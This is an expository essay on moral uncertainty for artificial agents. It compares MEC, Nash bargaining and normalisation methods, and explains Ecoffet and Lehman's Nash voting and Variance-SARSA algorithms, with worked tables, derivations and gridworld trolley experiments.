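A sequence of choices is dominated if it is worse under every theory than some other sequence the agent could have followed. This can happen without a cycle. Newberry and Ord point out that a theory's number of delegates depends only on credence, so a parliament that considers each decision separately cannot account for which decision matters more under each theory. Its delegates cannot concede a minor issue in return for winning a major one.

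Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate $1 million to help prevent human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. In each cell below, the utilitarian score comes first and the common-sense score second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
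|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, killing one person is only 1 point better than letting two die, but funding extinction-risk work is 19 points better than supporting homeless people. Under common-sense morality, letting two die is 19 points better than killing one, and supporting homeless people is 1 point better than funding extinction-risk work.

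Suppose Jenny applies the Nash bargaining solution to each choice separately, with the worst case as the disagreement point. With two options and two opposed theories, the solution is a lottery that matches her credences, so she tosses a fair coin for each choice. Each cell of the table then has a 25% chance, including killing someone and funding the homeless, which scores −9 under both theories. Her expected score is 0 under both.

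If she bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and funds the extinction-risk work. This scores 9 under each theory, which is better under both than the two coin tosses. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier, it is (−10, −10), and each theory gains 19 from the compromise. Either theory's favourite combination would leave the other with no gain.

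The compromise remains the solution for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%, so Jenny's credences needn't be equal. Adding a small probability t of the utilitarian favourite would raise the utilitarian gain by t and lower the common-sense gain by 19t. That increases the Nash product only if her credence in utilitarianism is above 95%. By symmetry, adding a small probability of the common-sense favourite increases it only if that credence is below 5%.

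Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate version a small-world model and the combined version a grander-world model. The two still differ if majority rule replaces the coin tosses. If Jenny had 51% credence in utilitarianism, separate votes would lead her to kill one person and fund the extinction-risk work. That sequence is not dominated, but it gains only 1 point under utilitarianism and loses 19 points under a theory in which she has 49% credence.

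### Why a fixed scale helps

MEC avoids this problem because, if Jenny's scores are on a common scale, it leads her to the same combination whether she makes the two decisions separately or jointly. Killing one person changes expected choiceworthiness by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 19 = −9, so she should let the two die. Funding the extinction-risk work instead of homeless support changes it by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9, so she should fund the extinction-risk work.

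This works because each combination's total is the sum of the totals for its parts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the condition that the theories treat the two issues as separable. If the value of Jenny's donation depended on whether she had killed someone, she would have to consider the choices together under MEC too.

Jenny has to keep the scale fixed to avoid dominated plans, but the scale doesn't have to be correct. If every theory rates one plan below another, that plan also has a lower weighted total, whatever positive weights she uses. An arbitrary exchange rate between theories may still lead to bad decisions, because it affects which of the remaining plans she chooses. Doubling the common-sense scores, for example, would change the credences at which she switches from one combination to another.

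Normalising the scores separately for each choice gives up this advantage. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves the point with this example:

| Option | Theory 1 (40%) | Theory 2 (30%) | Theory 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options available, normalising by variance or range always favours the one with more credence behind it. B beats A and C beats B, each by 70% to 30%, but A beats C by 60% to 40%, so the agent's choices form a cycle. If the agent instead treats the scores in the table as already on a common scale, the totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the order is the same in every pairing.

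The paper calls this choice-by-choice method narrow normalisation. It favours a broad version, which equalises the theories' expected variance over all the sets of options the agent might face, weighting each set by the probability the agent gave to facing it before it had any evidence. If the weights came from the agent's current beliefs, the exchange rate between theories would shift as the agent learned. The agent might then choose A knowing that making this choice would cause it to wish it had chosen B.

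The broad version avoids the cycle because it uses the same exchange rate for every decision. The paper concedes that this version is much harder to use, but replies that it is describing what makes a choice correct, and that finding a rule people can follow is a separate problem. A programmer, though, needs to solve that separate problem.

### Credences that change between choices

An agent's moral credences may also change from one decision to the next. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows how this can produce a dominated plan. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn of a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It doesn't know which. The choice it then faces depends on the news:

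| News | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours theory 1 | Partisan | 5 | 1 |
| Favours theory 1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Favours theory 2 | Partisan | 1 | 5 |
| Favours theory 2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent takes the partisan option whatever the news is. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the news will favour it, so the expected score of this plan on theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The result for theory 2 is the same. Always choosing the compromise would score 4 on either theory.

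Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option, the Borda count, range normalisation and variance voting also lead to the partisan plan, if the last three consider only the available options. Bargaining separately after the news does slightly better but is still dominated. If the Nash solution gives the partisan option a 60% chance each time, the expected score is 3.64 on each theory.

His explanation is general. Without comparisons between theories, the agent knows only that the theories disagree about each choice and that one of them is more credible, so it seems to have no alternative to following that one. If it also ignores options that it can no longer reach, it has to follow the dominated plan. The assumption that the news determines which choice the agent faces may seem strange, and Gustafsson gives a more complicated example without it.

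One response is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it even if the plan no longer looks best later. A single Nash bargain over complete plans, made before the news arrives, would select the compromise in both cases. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing justifies giving the starting moment special authority. He objects similarly to broad normalisation, because it would make what an agent should do now depend on probabilities it held in the past.

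The complaint about the starting moment seems weaker for an artificial agent, because its designer must fix its rules before deployment anyway. Ignoring moral evidence is a more serious problem. A plan can include instructions for responding to new arguments, but only the kinds that somebody foresaw.

### How wide should a decision be?

A single decision covering the agent's whole life would allow every possible trade. Newberry and Ord note that it would also remove any arbitrariness about where one motion ends and the next begins. But nobody could work out such a decision. Jenny's two choices produce four combinations, 20 such choices produce more than a million, and a full plan would also have to cover every situation that might arise. Narrower decisions are manageable, but they bring back the cycles and missed trades.

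Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious objection to Nash bargaining. Any usable rule has to work with small-world models, and an agent's situation can be divided into such models in many ways. They therefore want a rule that gives much the same answer under a wide variety of divisions, and Jenny's case shows that the Nash solution fails to do this. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC with normalised scores has a small-worlds problem too, so the objection does not favour every form of MEC over Nash bargaining.

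Newberry and Ord leave the scope of each motion to common sense, and they correctly point out that other accounts of moral uncertainty also take the decision and its options as given. But MEC with a fixed scale gives Jenny the same answer however she divides her choices, as long as they are separable. Common sense also doesn't settle whether she should hold one vote or two, since each of her choices has serious moral stakes and clear options, and either would be reasonable.

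Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite answer, which they call decisionism. An agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as options in a single choice and pick the compromise. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, so the rule rarely requires anyone to consider one.

This gives the right result for Jenny, but Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what an agent needs to be able to decide on a plan. For software, the answer would presumably depend on memory and computing power. Two agents with the same credences and values could then act differently because one could plan 50 steps ahead and the other only five. An upgrade that let an agent plan further ahead could change its moral verdicts without giving it any new moral evidence. Decisionism also doesn't cover choices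 the agent did not foresee. Lloyd's contracts over time could handle some of these, but only if the agent reconstructs its past decisions.

### Fanaticism, timidity and cycles

Newberry and Ord also argue that resisting fanaticism may require some inconsistency. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 result that every approach to empirical uncertainty is reckless (which corresponds to fanaticism), too timid, or intransitive. An intransitive approach can favour A over B and B over C without favouring A over C.

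Suppose an agent is certain to receive some benefit, and someone repeatedly offers it a vastly larger benefit in exchange for a 1% reduction in its chance of success. A timid agent refuses at some point, however large the new benefit. If the agent thinks every exchange is an improvement and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last gamble to the certain benefit it started with. After 1,000 exchanges, its chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000, and further exchanges can make the chance as small as we like. The agent can avoid this reckless preference only by being timid or intransitive.

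Newberry and Ord conclude that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitivity, and suggest that timid approaches might be worth exploring. This weakens the support that the examples of cycles seem to give MEC, because MEC achieves its consistency by accepting fanaticism. But the result only partly defends the parliament, since the Condorcet cycle needs just three ordinary rankings, and Jenny's coin tosses involve no tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes. A rule could avoid both failures without becoming fanatical about extreme cases.

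### Acting at every time step

The problem is especially serious for a reinforcement learning agent, which may choose thousands of actions in a short time. If it applies a voting or bargaining rule separately at each step, it is using the smallest possible worlds. If Jenny were such an agent and made her two choices one after the other, bargaining at each step would lead her to toss both coins, even if she could predict the second choice while making the first.

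The agent could instead bargain over policies. A policy specifies an action for every state the agent might reach, so it is a complete plan for a limited environment. Good policies are comparatively easy to learn under MEC, because the credence-weighted rewards from different steps add up. Rewards don't add up under the Nash product, because how much another point matters for one theory depends on that theory's total gain over the whole policy, including gains from steps the agent has not yet taken.

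Even a bargain over policies covers only a limited span of decisions. Designers usually divide an agent's experience into episodes, each a single run from a starting state to an end. If an episode ended between Jenny's two choices, a bargain within each episode would again miss the compromise, and the designer would have settled a moral question by deciding when to reset the simulation. Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting still holds a vote at each step but limits the total votes each theory can cast across the episode, so using fewer votes on one choice leaves more to influence another.

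## Nash voting: learning agents whose theories spend a vote budget

Philosophers usually describe moral choices as choices between large options, such as saving a person's life. A robot would save a life through hundreds of small actions, such as rotating one joint of its arm by three degrees, an example from Ecoffet and Lehman. Few such actions matter morally in themselves, so a rule for moral uncertainty has to consider what each action leads to, including the decisions the agent will face later.

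The standard framework for sequential decisions in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the world moves to a new state s′. The chance of each new state depends only on s and a. In a trolley simulation, the state might be the positions of the agent, the trolley and the people, and the actions might be to move one square or stay still. The agent gets a reward after every step. Its policy, π, specifies what it does in each state. The value function Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes a in s and follows π afterwards.

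### One value function per theory

Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with a choiceworthiness function for each theory, Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which scores every step on theory i's own scale. The designer sets the credences in advance, and they stay fixed while the agent acts. Each theory then has its own value function:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[dᵢ(0)Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + dᵢ(1)Wᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂) + …]

Here E is the expected value, s and a are the first state and action, and the agent follows π after that. The factor dᵢ(k) is the weight of a step k steps in the future under theory i. Theories could weight the future differently, but Ecoffet and Lehman set every weight to 1 because their episodes are short.

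The policy π in this definition is the compromise that the agent follows, which may differ from the policy that theory i favours. Suppose a theory favours opening the door of a burning house only because the agent could then go in and rescue someone. If the other theories will outvote it on going in, opening the door achieves nothing by that theory's standards, so Qᵢ for opening the door should be low.

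### How a vote works

Proportional say is the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. In Ecoffet and Lehman's more precise version, theories have proportional say if they all start with the same voting budget, the same rule determines how much of that budget their votes use, and the agent then multiplies their votes by their credences.

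Their first algorithm, Nash voting, puts this into practice. At every time step:

1. Each theory gives every available action a vote, which can be any number. A negative number is a vote against the action.
2. The agent works out the cost of each theory's votes. If a theory has overspent, the agent shrinks its votes until they cost exactly what the theory has left.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
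4. The agent deducts the cost from each theory's budget. A theory with nothing left has no votes until the next episode.

In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman work through one step of Nash voting for a trolley problem. Each theory's votes reduce its budget by the sum of their absolute values.

| | Credence | Budget | Vote for doing nothing | Vote for switching | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
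| Theory 1 | 20% | 3.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 | 80% | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and switching gets −0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent switches the trolley. Theory 1 loses although it spent twice as much as theory 2, and it does not get its votes back. If theory 2 had tried to vote −2 and 2, at a cost of 4, the agent would have scaled these votes down to −1.05 and 1.05, which would have used up the theory's remaining budget.

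The procedure does not depend on the units of a theory's choiceworthiness scores. Unspent votes add no choiceworthiness, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten does not change its best way to vote.

A similar system without budgets shows why this matters. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) simulated a robot that delivers food to cats in a shelter. Each cat has its own policy, and the policies bid for control of the robot. Without a penalty for bidding, all the policies overbid and performance suffered, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the bid from the bidder's reward. This is reasonable when every objective is to feed a cat and the rewards are on the same scale. With moral theories, the penalty would bring back the problem of units, because a theory whose scores were ten times as large could bid ten times as much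 and lose the same share of its reward.

### The price of a vote

If a vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size, as in the trolley example, Nash voting resembles cumulative voting, in which people can give several votes to one candidate. If a vote uses up the square of its size, Nash voting resembles quadratic voting. Neither system normally allows negative votes.

Economists who design voting systems generally prefer the quadratic cost because it encourages voters to show how much they care about each decision. Suppose a theory has a budget of 10 for two decisions, and the first matters three times as much under that theory as the second. Suppose also that each extra vote is equally likely to sway either decision. With an absolute cost, the theory should put all 10 votes on the first decision. With a quadratic cost, each further vote on a decision uses more of the budget than the last,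 so the best plan is three votes on the first and one on the second, which uses the whole budget (3² + 1² = 10).

Ecoffet and Lehman nevertheless use the absolute cost for their main results, because training was much more stable with it. With a quadratic cost, the agent in one of their problems told a lie that served no purpose under either theory.

The quadratic cost also makes it important to weight votes, not budgets, by credence. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%, and their budgets are 0.6 and 0.4. Since a budget of b buys √b votes, utilitarianism can cast about 0.77 votes and deontology about 0.63. Utilitarianism wins with 55% of the votes, which is less than its 60% credence.

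Suppose the designer splits deontology into two nearly identical theories with 20% credence each. Each has a budget of 0.2, enough for about 0.45 votes. Together they cast 0.89 votes and win with 54% of the votes cast, although the agent's moral outlook has not changed. Splitting a theory into n equal parts multiplies its votes by √n, so a designer could make almost any view prevail by splitting it into enough versions. My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories, but under that rule splitting a theory weakens it.

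If every theory instead has a budget of 1 and the agent scales the votes, utilitarianism has 0.6 weighted votes and each version of deontology has 0.2. Utilitarianism wins by 0.6 to 0.4 whether or not deontology is split. With an absolute cost, the two methods of scaling are equivalent.

### Learning to vote

No formula gives a theory's best votes, because they depend on what the other theories do. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give each theory its own neural network, which takes the state and the budget as inputs and produces a vote for each action. In their experiments, two networks usually compete. Each learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a network in small steps towards choices that turned out better than expected. Each network is trained only to maximise its own theory's total choiceworthiness over the episode.

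Ideally, training ends in a Nash equilibrium, a set of voting strategies in which no theory could gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash voting is named after this equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, in which the theories agree on a deal. In Nash voting they make no agreements, so any compromise has to come from competition.

Competing networks can work well. Shabadi and Mallik also used PPO, and in the version of their system where every bidder pays, the cat-feeding robot completed about 73 more requests than it missed, while the best robot controlled by a single network missed about 14 more than it completed. But they measured success by summing all the objectives, and the central difficulty with moral theories is that nobody knows how to add them up.

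### Tactical voting

The networks learn to exploit one another. Ecoffet and Lehman distinguish strategic voting, in which a voter misrepresents its preferences because it knows the rules, from tactical voting, in which it also uses knowledge of the other voters. For example, a tactical voter spends no votes on preventing a disaster that its opponents would vote against anyway, and saves them for issues where they disagree.

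Tactical voting can prevent a good compromise. In the earlier table, options A, B and C score 0, 99 and 100 under theory 1 and 100, 99 and 0 under theory 2. If theory 1 has 60% credence and both theories must vote in proportion to how far each option is above or below their average score, B wins easily. But if they can vote tactically, theory 1 can gain one more point by putting its whole budget on C. Theory 2 cannot stop C because it has only 40% of the weighted votes.

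The same reasoning applies to any single decision where votes have an absolute cost. A theory with more than half the credence can always get its favourite option, even if it gains very little and the others lose a lot.

So it also matters how the designer groups theories. Ecoffet and Lehman propose that the agent first use MEC to merge all theories that share a scale. In the earlier example with one ordinal theory and two scoring theories, merging the scoring theories gives them a majority. Nash voting would therefore reproduce the perverse result that MacAskill and colleagues tried to avoid, in which A wins only after the agent loses its credence in the theory that scores A highest.

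With a quadratic cost, a narrow majority may not be safe even in a single decision. Suppose there are three options and theory 1 has 52% credence. Its safest plan is to vote 0.82 for its favourite and −0.41 for each of the others, which gives its favourite a lead of about 1.22. Theory 2 can vote 0.71 for one of the others and −0.71 for theory 1's favourite, a difference of 1.41 in the opposite direction. After weighting by credence, theory 2 wins by 0.68 to 0.64. Theory 1 needs about 54% credence to guarantee a win. Below that, each theory has to guess the other's votes to choose its own best votes, which may be one reason training with a quadratic cost was so unstable.

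### Jenny's budget

When one budget covers several decisions, each theory has an incentive to concentrate its votes on the decisions that matter most under it. In Jenny's case, the first choice (killing one person or letting two die) matters most under common-sense morality, and the second (which cause to fund) matters most under utilitarianism. If the theories have exactly equal credence, there is an equilibrium in which common-sense morality spends everything on the first choice and utilitarianism spends everything on the second. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the extinction-risk work, the compromise that bargaining over each choice separately did not reach.

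The equilibrium disappears if Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is 51%. Suppose the cost is absolute, so that utilitarianism has 51 weighted votes to spend over the two choices and common-sense morality has 49:

| Utilitarian votes (first, second) | Common-sense votes (first, second) | Result | Scores (utilitarian, common-sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 50 | 49, 0 | Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9, 9 |
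| 50, 1 | 49, 0 | Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 |
| 50, 1 | 0, 49 | Kill one, support homeless people | −9, −9 |
| 1, 50 | 0, 49 | Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 |

In each row after the first, one theory improves its score by changing its votes from the row above. From the last row, common-sense morality can improve its score by moving its votes back to the first choice, which restores the first row. Utilitarianism can win both choices against any fixed plan from common-sense morality, and common-sense morality can win one of them against any fixed plan from utilitarianism. This means no fixed pair of plans is stable, and any equilibrium must involve random votes.

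This structure is a Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, studied a voting version in which each committee member has a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues. The minority has to concentrate its votes unpredictably. In laboratory experiments, people did not follow the equilibrium strategies exactly, but the minority won about as often as theory predicted. It won 25% of the time when it was half the size of the majority and 33% when it was two-thirds the size.

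This is encouraging for designers, because it suggests that voters can make mistakes without losing their overall share of influence. But every issue in the experiment was equally important. Jenny's case is different, because winning the wrong choice leads to the outcome in the third row, which is terrible under both theories.

Casella and colleagues also show that group members who randomise independently often cannot reproduce the strategy a single commander would use. Splitting a theory into separately trained copies might therefore change the result of Nash voting over several decisions, even though scaling the votes keeps the copies' total weight the same.

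### Unstable training

Ecoffet and Lehman found that training with Nash voting often failed to stabilize. For each unstable experiment, they published 20 plots showing which action the agent chose at different credences and stakes. In the main text, they used the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium, instead of the one from the end of training. Their published results for these experiments are therefore better evidence of what the rule would do in equilibrium than of what a trained agent will do. In one experiment, where the agent faced a three-option trolley problem twice in an episode, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

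Tuning may explain some of this, since Shabadi and Mallik report that very small updates and large batches of experience were crucial for stable training in their system. But better tuning cannot produce a stable set of fixed votes where none exists. They prove that every equilibrium of a bidding round involves random bids when at least three policies bid, all of them forfeit their bids whether they win or lose, and control is worth a different amount to each of the top three. If control is worth 10 to the top policy and 8 to the next, the top policy wins only 60% of the time.

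Budgets make the problem harder. *All-Pay Bidding Games on Graphs* (Avni, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec, 2019) analyses games in which two players with limited budgets bid for the right to make each move, and both pay whatever they bid. Even in simple games, the best strategy may require choosing at random among infinitely many bids. The paper also gives an efficient way to approximate the best strategy in games that never return to an earlier position. The players in these games have directly opposed goals, however, whereas moral theories often agree about a great deal.

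A realistic agent would also need more than two theories. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) designed planning software in which separate policies bid from fixed budgets to choose the next action, but it could handle only two objectives. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) extends the approach to more than two. Those objectives are conditions that a path either meets or fails, and the aim is to meet them all. This is impossible when moral theories make incompatible demands.

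### Arrow's conditions

Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option the agent does not choose will not change its choice. They also conjecture that it violates the Pareto condition, so the agent may choose an option when every theory prefers another. They prove neither claim.

Jenny's case supports the claim about the Pareto condition. If common-sense morality never saved its votes for the second choice, utilitarianism could safely win both choices. But common-sense morality has no reason to save its votes unless utilitarianism sometimes contests the first choice. So in any equilibrium the third row has some chance of being the outcome, although both theories rank it far below the first.

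The evidence on irrelevant alternatives is weaker. It comes from an experiment with two theories and one moral choice per episode, in which adding a disastrous option did not affect the result. In that setting, the winner is whichever option the theory with more credence ranks highest, and adding an option that it ranks lower will not change the winner. My Favourite Theory would pass the same test. A harder test would use three theories, none with a majority, and several decisions.

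### Bankrupting a rival

Ecoffet and Lehman also warn that a theory might steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high for other theories, to make those theories use up their budgets. They did not test whether this happens. Bidders with limited funds have a similar incentive in auctions, where driving up the price of one item can leave a rival unable to afford the next.

Suppose an agent has 30% credence in theory 1 and 35% in each of two others. Theory 1 could vote to take the agent into a situation where theories 2 and 3 strongly prefer opposite outcomes. If they spend their whole budgets opposing each other, theory 1 can decide everything for the rest of the episode. The agent would have sought out a moral emergency because of its voting rule, even though theories 2 and 3 might both have preferred to avoid it.

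Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help. The designer also knows the moral theories' preferences, unlike those of human voters, so the agent could compute each theory's votes directly from its value function. The theories would then have no opportunity to bluff or to drain a rival's budget.

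## Variance voting in a learning agent

Under Nash voting, each theory's network can cast any votes within its budget, so it learns to vote tactically. The second algorithm that Ecoffet and Lehman propose removes this freedom by requiring a theory's votes to be a positive affine rescaling of its value function Qᵢ. If a theory rates one action only slightly above another, it gives that action only slightly more votes.

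In a state s with k available actions, the agent calculates:

- the theory's mean value in that state, μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a);
- the average variance of its values over the states the agent visits, σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²];
- its vote for each action, Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/σᵢ.

The agent then takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, Σ CᵢVᵢ(s, a). Unlike variance voting in a single choice, this method uses a separate mean for each state but the same σᵢ in every state.

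The slides for Ecoffet and Lehman's conference talk give an example for one step of a trolley problem:

| | Credence | Value of doing nothing | Value of switching | Mean | σ | Vote for doing nothing | Vote for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20% | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Theory 2 | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching gets −0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.25 and doing nothing gets −0.25, so the agent switches the trolley.

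If the agent had measured the variance in this state alone, the theory with more credence would have won, as in any single choice between two options. With σ averaged over many states, theory 1 needs only 40% credence to win, because the gap between the two actions is three-quarters of its typical size under theory 1 and half under theory 2. The rule is therefore sensitive to stakes relative to what is usually at stake under the same theory. Steps on which no action matters under any theory reduce every σ in the same proportion, so they don't affect the result.

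In practice, Ecoffet and Lehman divide by √(σᵢ² + ε), where ε is one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions in every state. Such a theory has no effect on the vote. The constant makes the vote slightly dependent on units again, because a theory whose σ is far below 0.001 loses nearly all its influence. A designer could avoid this by not using very small numbers for any theory's scores.

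### The derivation from Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting with a quadratic cost. In an episode with n steps and k actions per step, every theory has a budget of nk. A theory's votes must have the form (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s))/αᵢ, so it can choose only αᵢ and βᵢ(s).

Changing βᵢ(s) changes the vote for every action by the same amount, so it can't change the winner. The theory should therefore choose the βᵢ(s) that minimizes the cost of its votes. That cost is the sum of the squared votes, which is smallest when βᵢ(s) is the mean, μᵢ(s).

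Reducing αᵢ makes all the theory's votes larger, so it should do this until they use up the whole budget:

Σₛ Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²/αᵢ² = nk

Solving for αᵢ² gives σᵢ², the theory's variance averaged over the n steps. Each theory's votes then have the same total cost, so the rule satisfies proportional say.

The derivation assumes that the agent passes through a fixed sequence of states whatever it does, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplifying assumption. In a real episode, the votes help determine which states come next, and therefore how much of the budget later votes will use. The derivation motivates the formula well, but it doesn't show that these votes would be a theory's best choice when they affect where the agent goes. The finished algorithm also keeps no running budget, so a theory can cast unusually large votes throughout one episode as long as its votes have the right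 average size over all episodes.

### Training with Variance-SARSA

The agent still has to learn the values and variances. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm for this, Variance-SARSA, extends a standard method called SARSA, which stands for "state, action, reward, state, action". Each theory has two small neural networks, one for Qᵢ and one for σᵢ². Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws random credences and feeds them to the networks along with the state.
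2. When the agent arrives in a new state s′, it works out the votes and selects the winning action, a′. Sometimes it selects a random action instead, so that it explores. It does this 10% of the time at first and never by the end of training.
3. The program compares each theory's previous estimate, Qᵢ(s, a), with a target, Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′). This is the choiceworthiness of the step the agent has just taken plus the estimated value of the action it has selected next. The discount factor γᵢ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one.
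4. The program also compares each theory's estimate of σᵢ² with the variance of its values in the current state. Minimising the squared error over many states moves the estimate towards their average.
5. The agent takes the selected action. At regular intervals, the program adjusts the networks to reduce both kinds of error.

Each training run lasted 10 million steps and took less than a day on one processor.

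### The illusion of control

Q-learning, a more common algorithm, would instead use Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) as the target in the third step. This treats the agent's next action as the best one available, which is reasonable when the agent has a single goal. With several theories, each theory's values would be calculated as if that theory will control the next action, although the others may outvote it. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control.

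They demonstrate it with a guard trolley problem. The agent can save X people on the track by pushing a large man, but first it has to lie to the guard who protects him. Under utilitarianism, lying scores 0, pushing the man scores −1 and letting the trolley hit the people scores −X. Under deontology, lying scores −0.5, pushing scores −4 and letting the trolley hit the people scores 0. Lying and then not pushing is pointless, because it breaks a rule and saves nobody.

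A simplified calculation shows how Q-learning can still lead to this result. Suppose X is 5, the agent has 40% credence in utilitarianism, and the scores are already on a common scale. Once the agent has lied, pushing gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in its favour and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 against it, so the agent will not push. The two algorithms value the earlier choice differently:

| Algorithm | Utilitarian value of lying / not lying | Deontological value of lying / not lying | Weighted advantage of lying |
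|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −1 / −5 | −0.5 / 0 | 1.3 |
| SARSA | −5 / −5 | −0.5 / 0 | −0.3 |

Under Q-learning, the utilitarian value of lying is calculated as if the agent will then push the man. The agent therefore lies, but the deontological votes then prevent the push. In this simplified version, the agent lies without pushing whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 11% and 50%. Under SARSA, the utilitarian value of lying is based on what the agent will actually do next, so lying has no benefit.

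In the gridworld experiment, the agent trained with Q-learning lied without pushing at many combinations of credence and X. The agent trained with Variance-SARSA did so only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to slight training errors, since the votes must be very precise when the credences are close to a boundary between two outcomes. They trained each version only once, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such errors would occur. But the failure of Q-learning has a clear theoretical explanation, and other researchers have found the same failure in tasks unrelated to ethics.

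In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars studied agents that add up the values of several subagents, each with its own reward. They showed that the agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn with SARSA, but not if they use Q-learning. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) explain that Q-learning adds up the values of each subagent's best future instead of finding the single future with the highest total value, so it overvalues states in which the subagents disagree.

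In the simplest example, an agent can wait or collect one of two rewards, and collecting either one ends the episode. Suppose both rewards are worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Each subagent values waiting at 0.9 because it expects to collect its own reward on the next step. Waiting scores 1.8 in total, while collecting a reward scores 1, so the agent waits forever. Making the policy partly random does not solve the problem.

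Laroche and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a maze game similar to Pac-Man, with a separate subagent for each possible fruit location. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the subagents instead evaluated the policy the agent was actually following, as in Variance-SARSA, it played almost perfectly.

### Pareto efficiency

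If the variances settle at fixed values during training, variance voting becomes a form of MEC. The means don't affect the choice, so the agent picks the action with the highest Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a), where each weight wᵢ is Cᵢ/σᵢ. By Russell and Zimdars's result, this is equivalent to training one ordinary agent on a single reward, Σ wᵢWᵢ(s, a, s′).

Ecoffet and Lehman use this equivalence to prove that the rule is Pareto efficient. Once training has found the best policy for the combined reward, no other policy can be better under every theory, because that policy's weighted sum would then be higher.

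Variance voting handles Jenny's two choices better than Nash voting, which had no stable set of fixed votes at 51% credence. The gaps between her options are 1 and 19 points under utilitarianism and 19 and 1 under common-sense morality, so both theories have the same σ, about 6.7. Their weights are therefore proportional to her credences. At any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%, she reaches the compromise of letting the two die and funding the extinction-risk work, even though she votes on one choice at a time.

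The equivalence with a single reward requires every theory to discount the future at the same rate. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments meet this requirement because no theory in them discounts the future, but the requirement is restrictive, since moral theories may disagree about how much the future matters.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how an agent can go wrong when it adds up objectives with different discount factors. The agent chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted totals for work and play gives 1.00 for playing every day, 3.00 for working every day and 3.20 for playing today and then always working. The agent therefore plays today, intending to start work tomorrow. But it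 faces the same choice tomorrow, so it ends up playing every day, for a total of 1.00.

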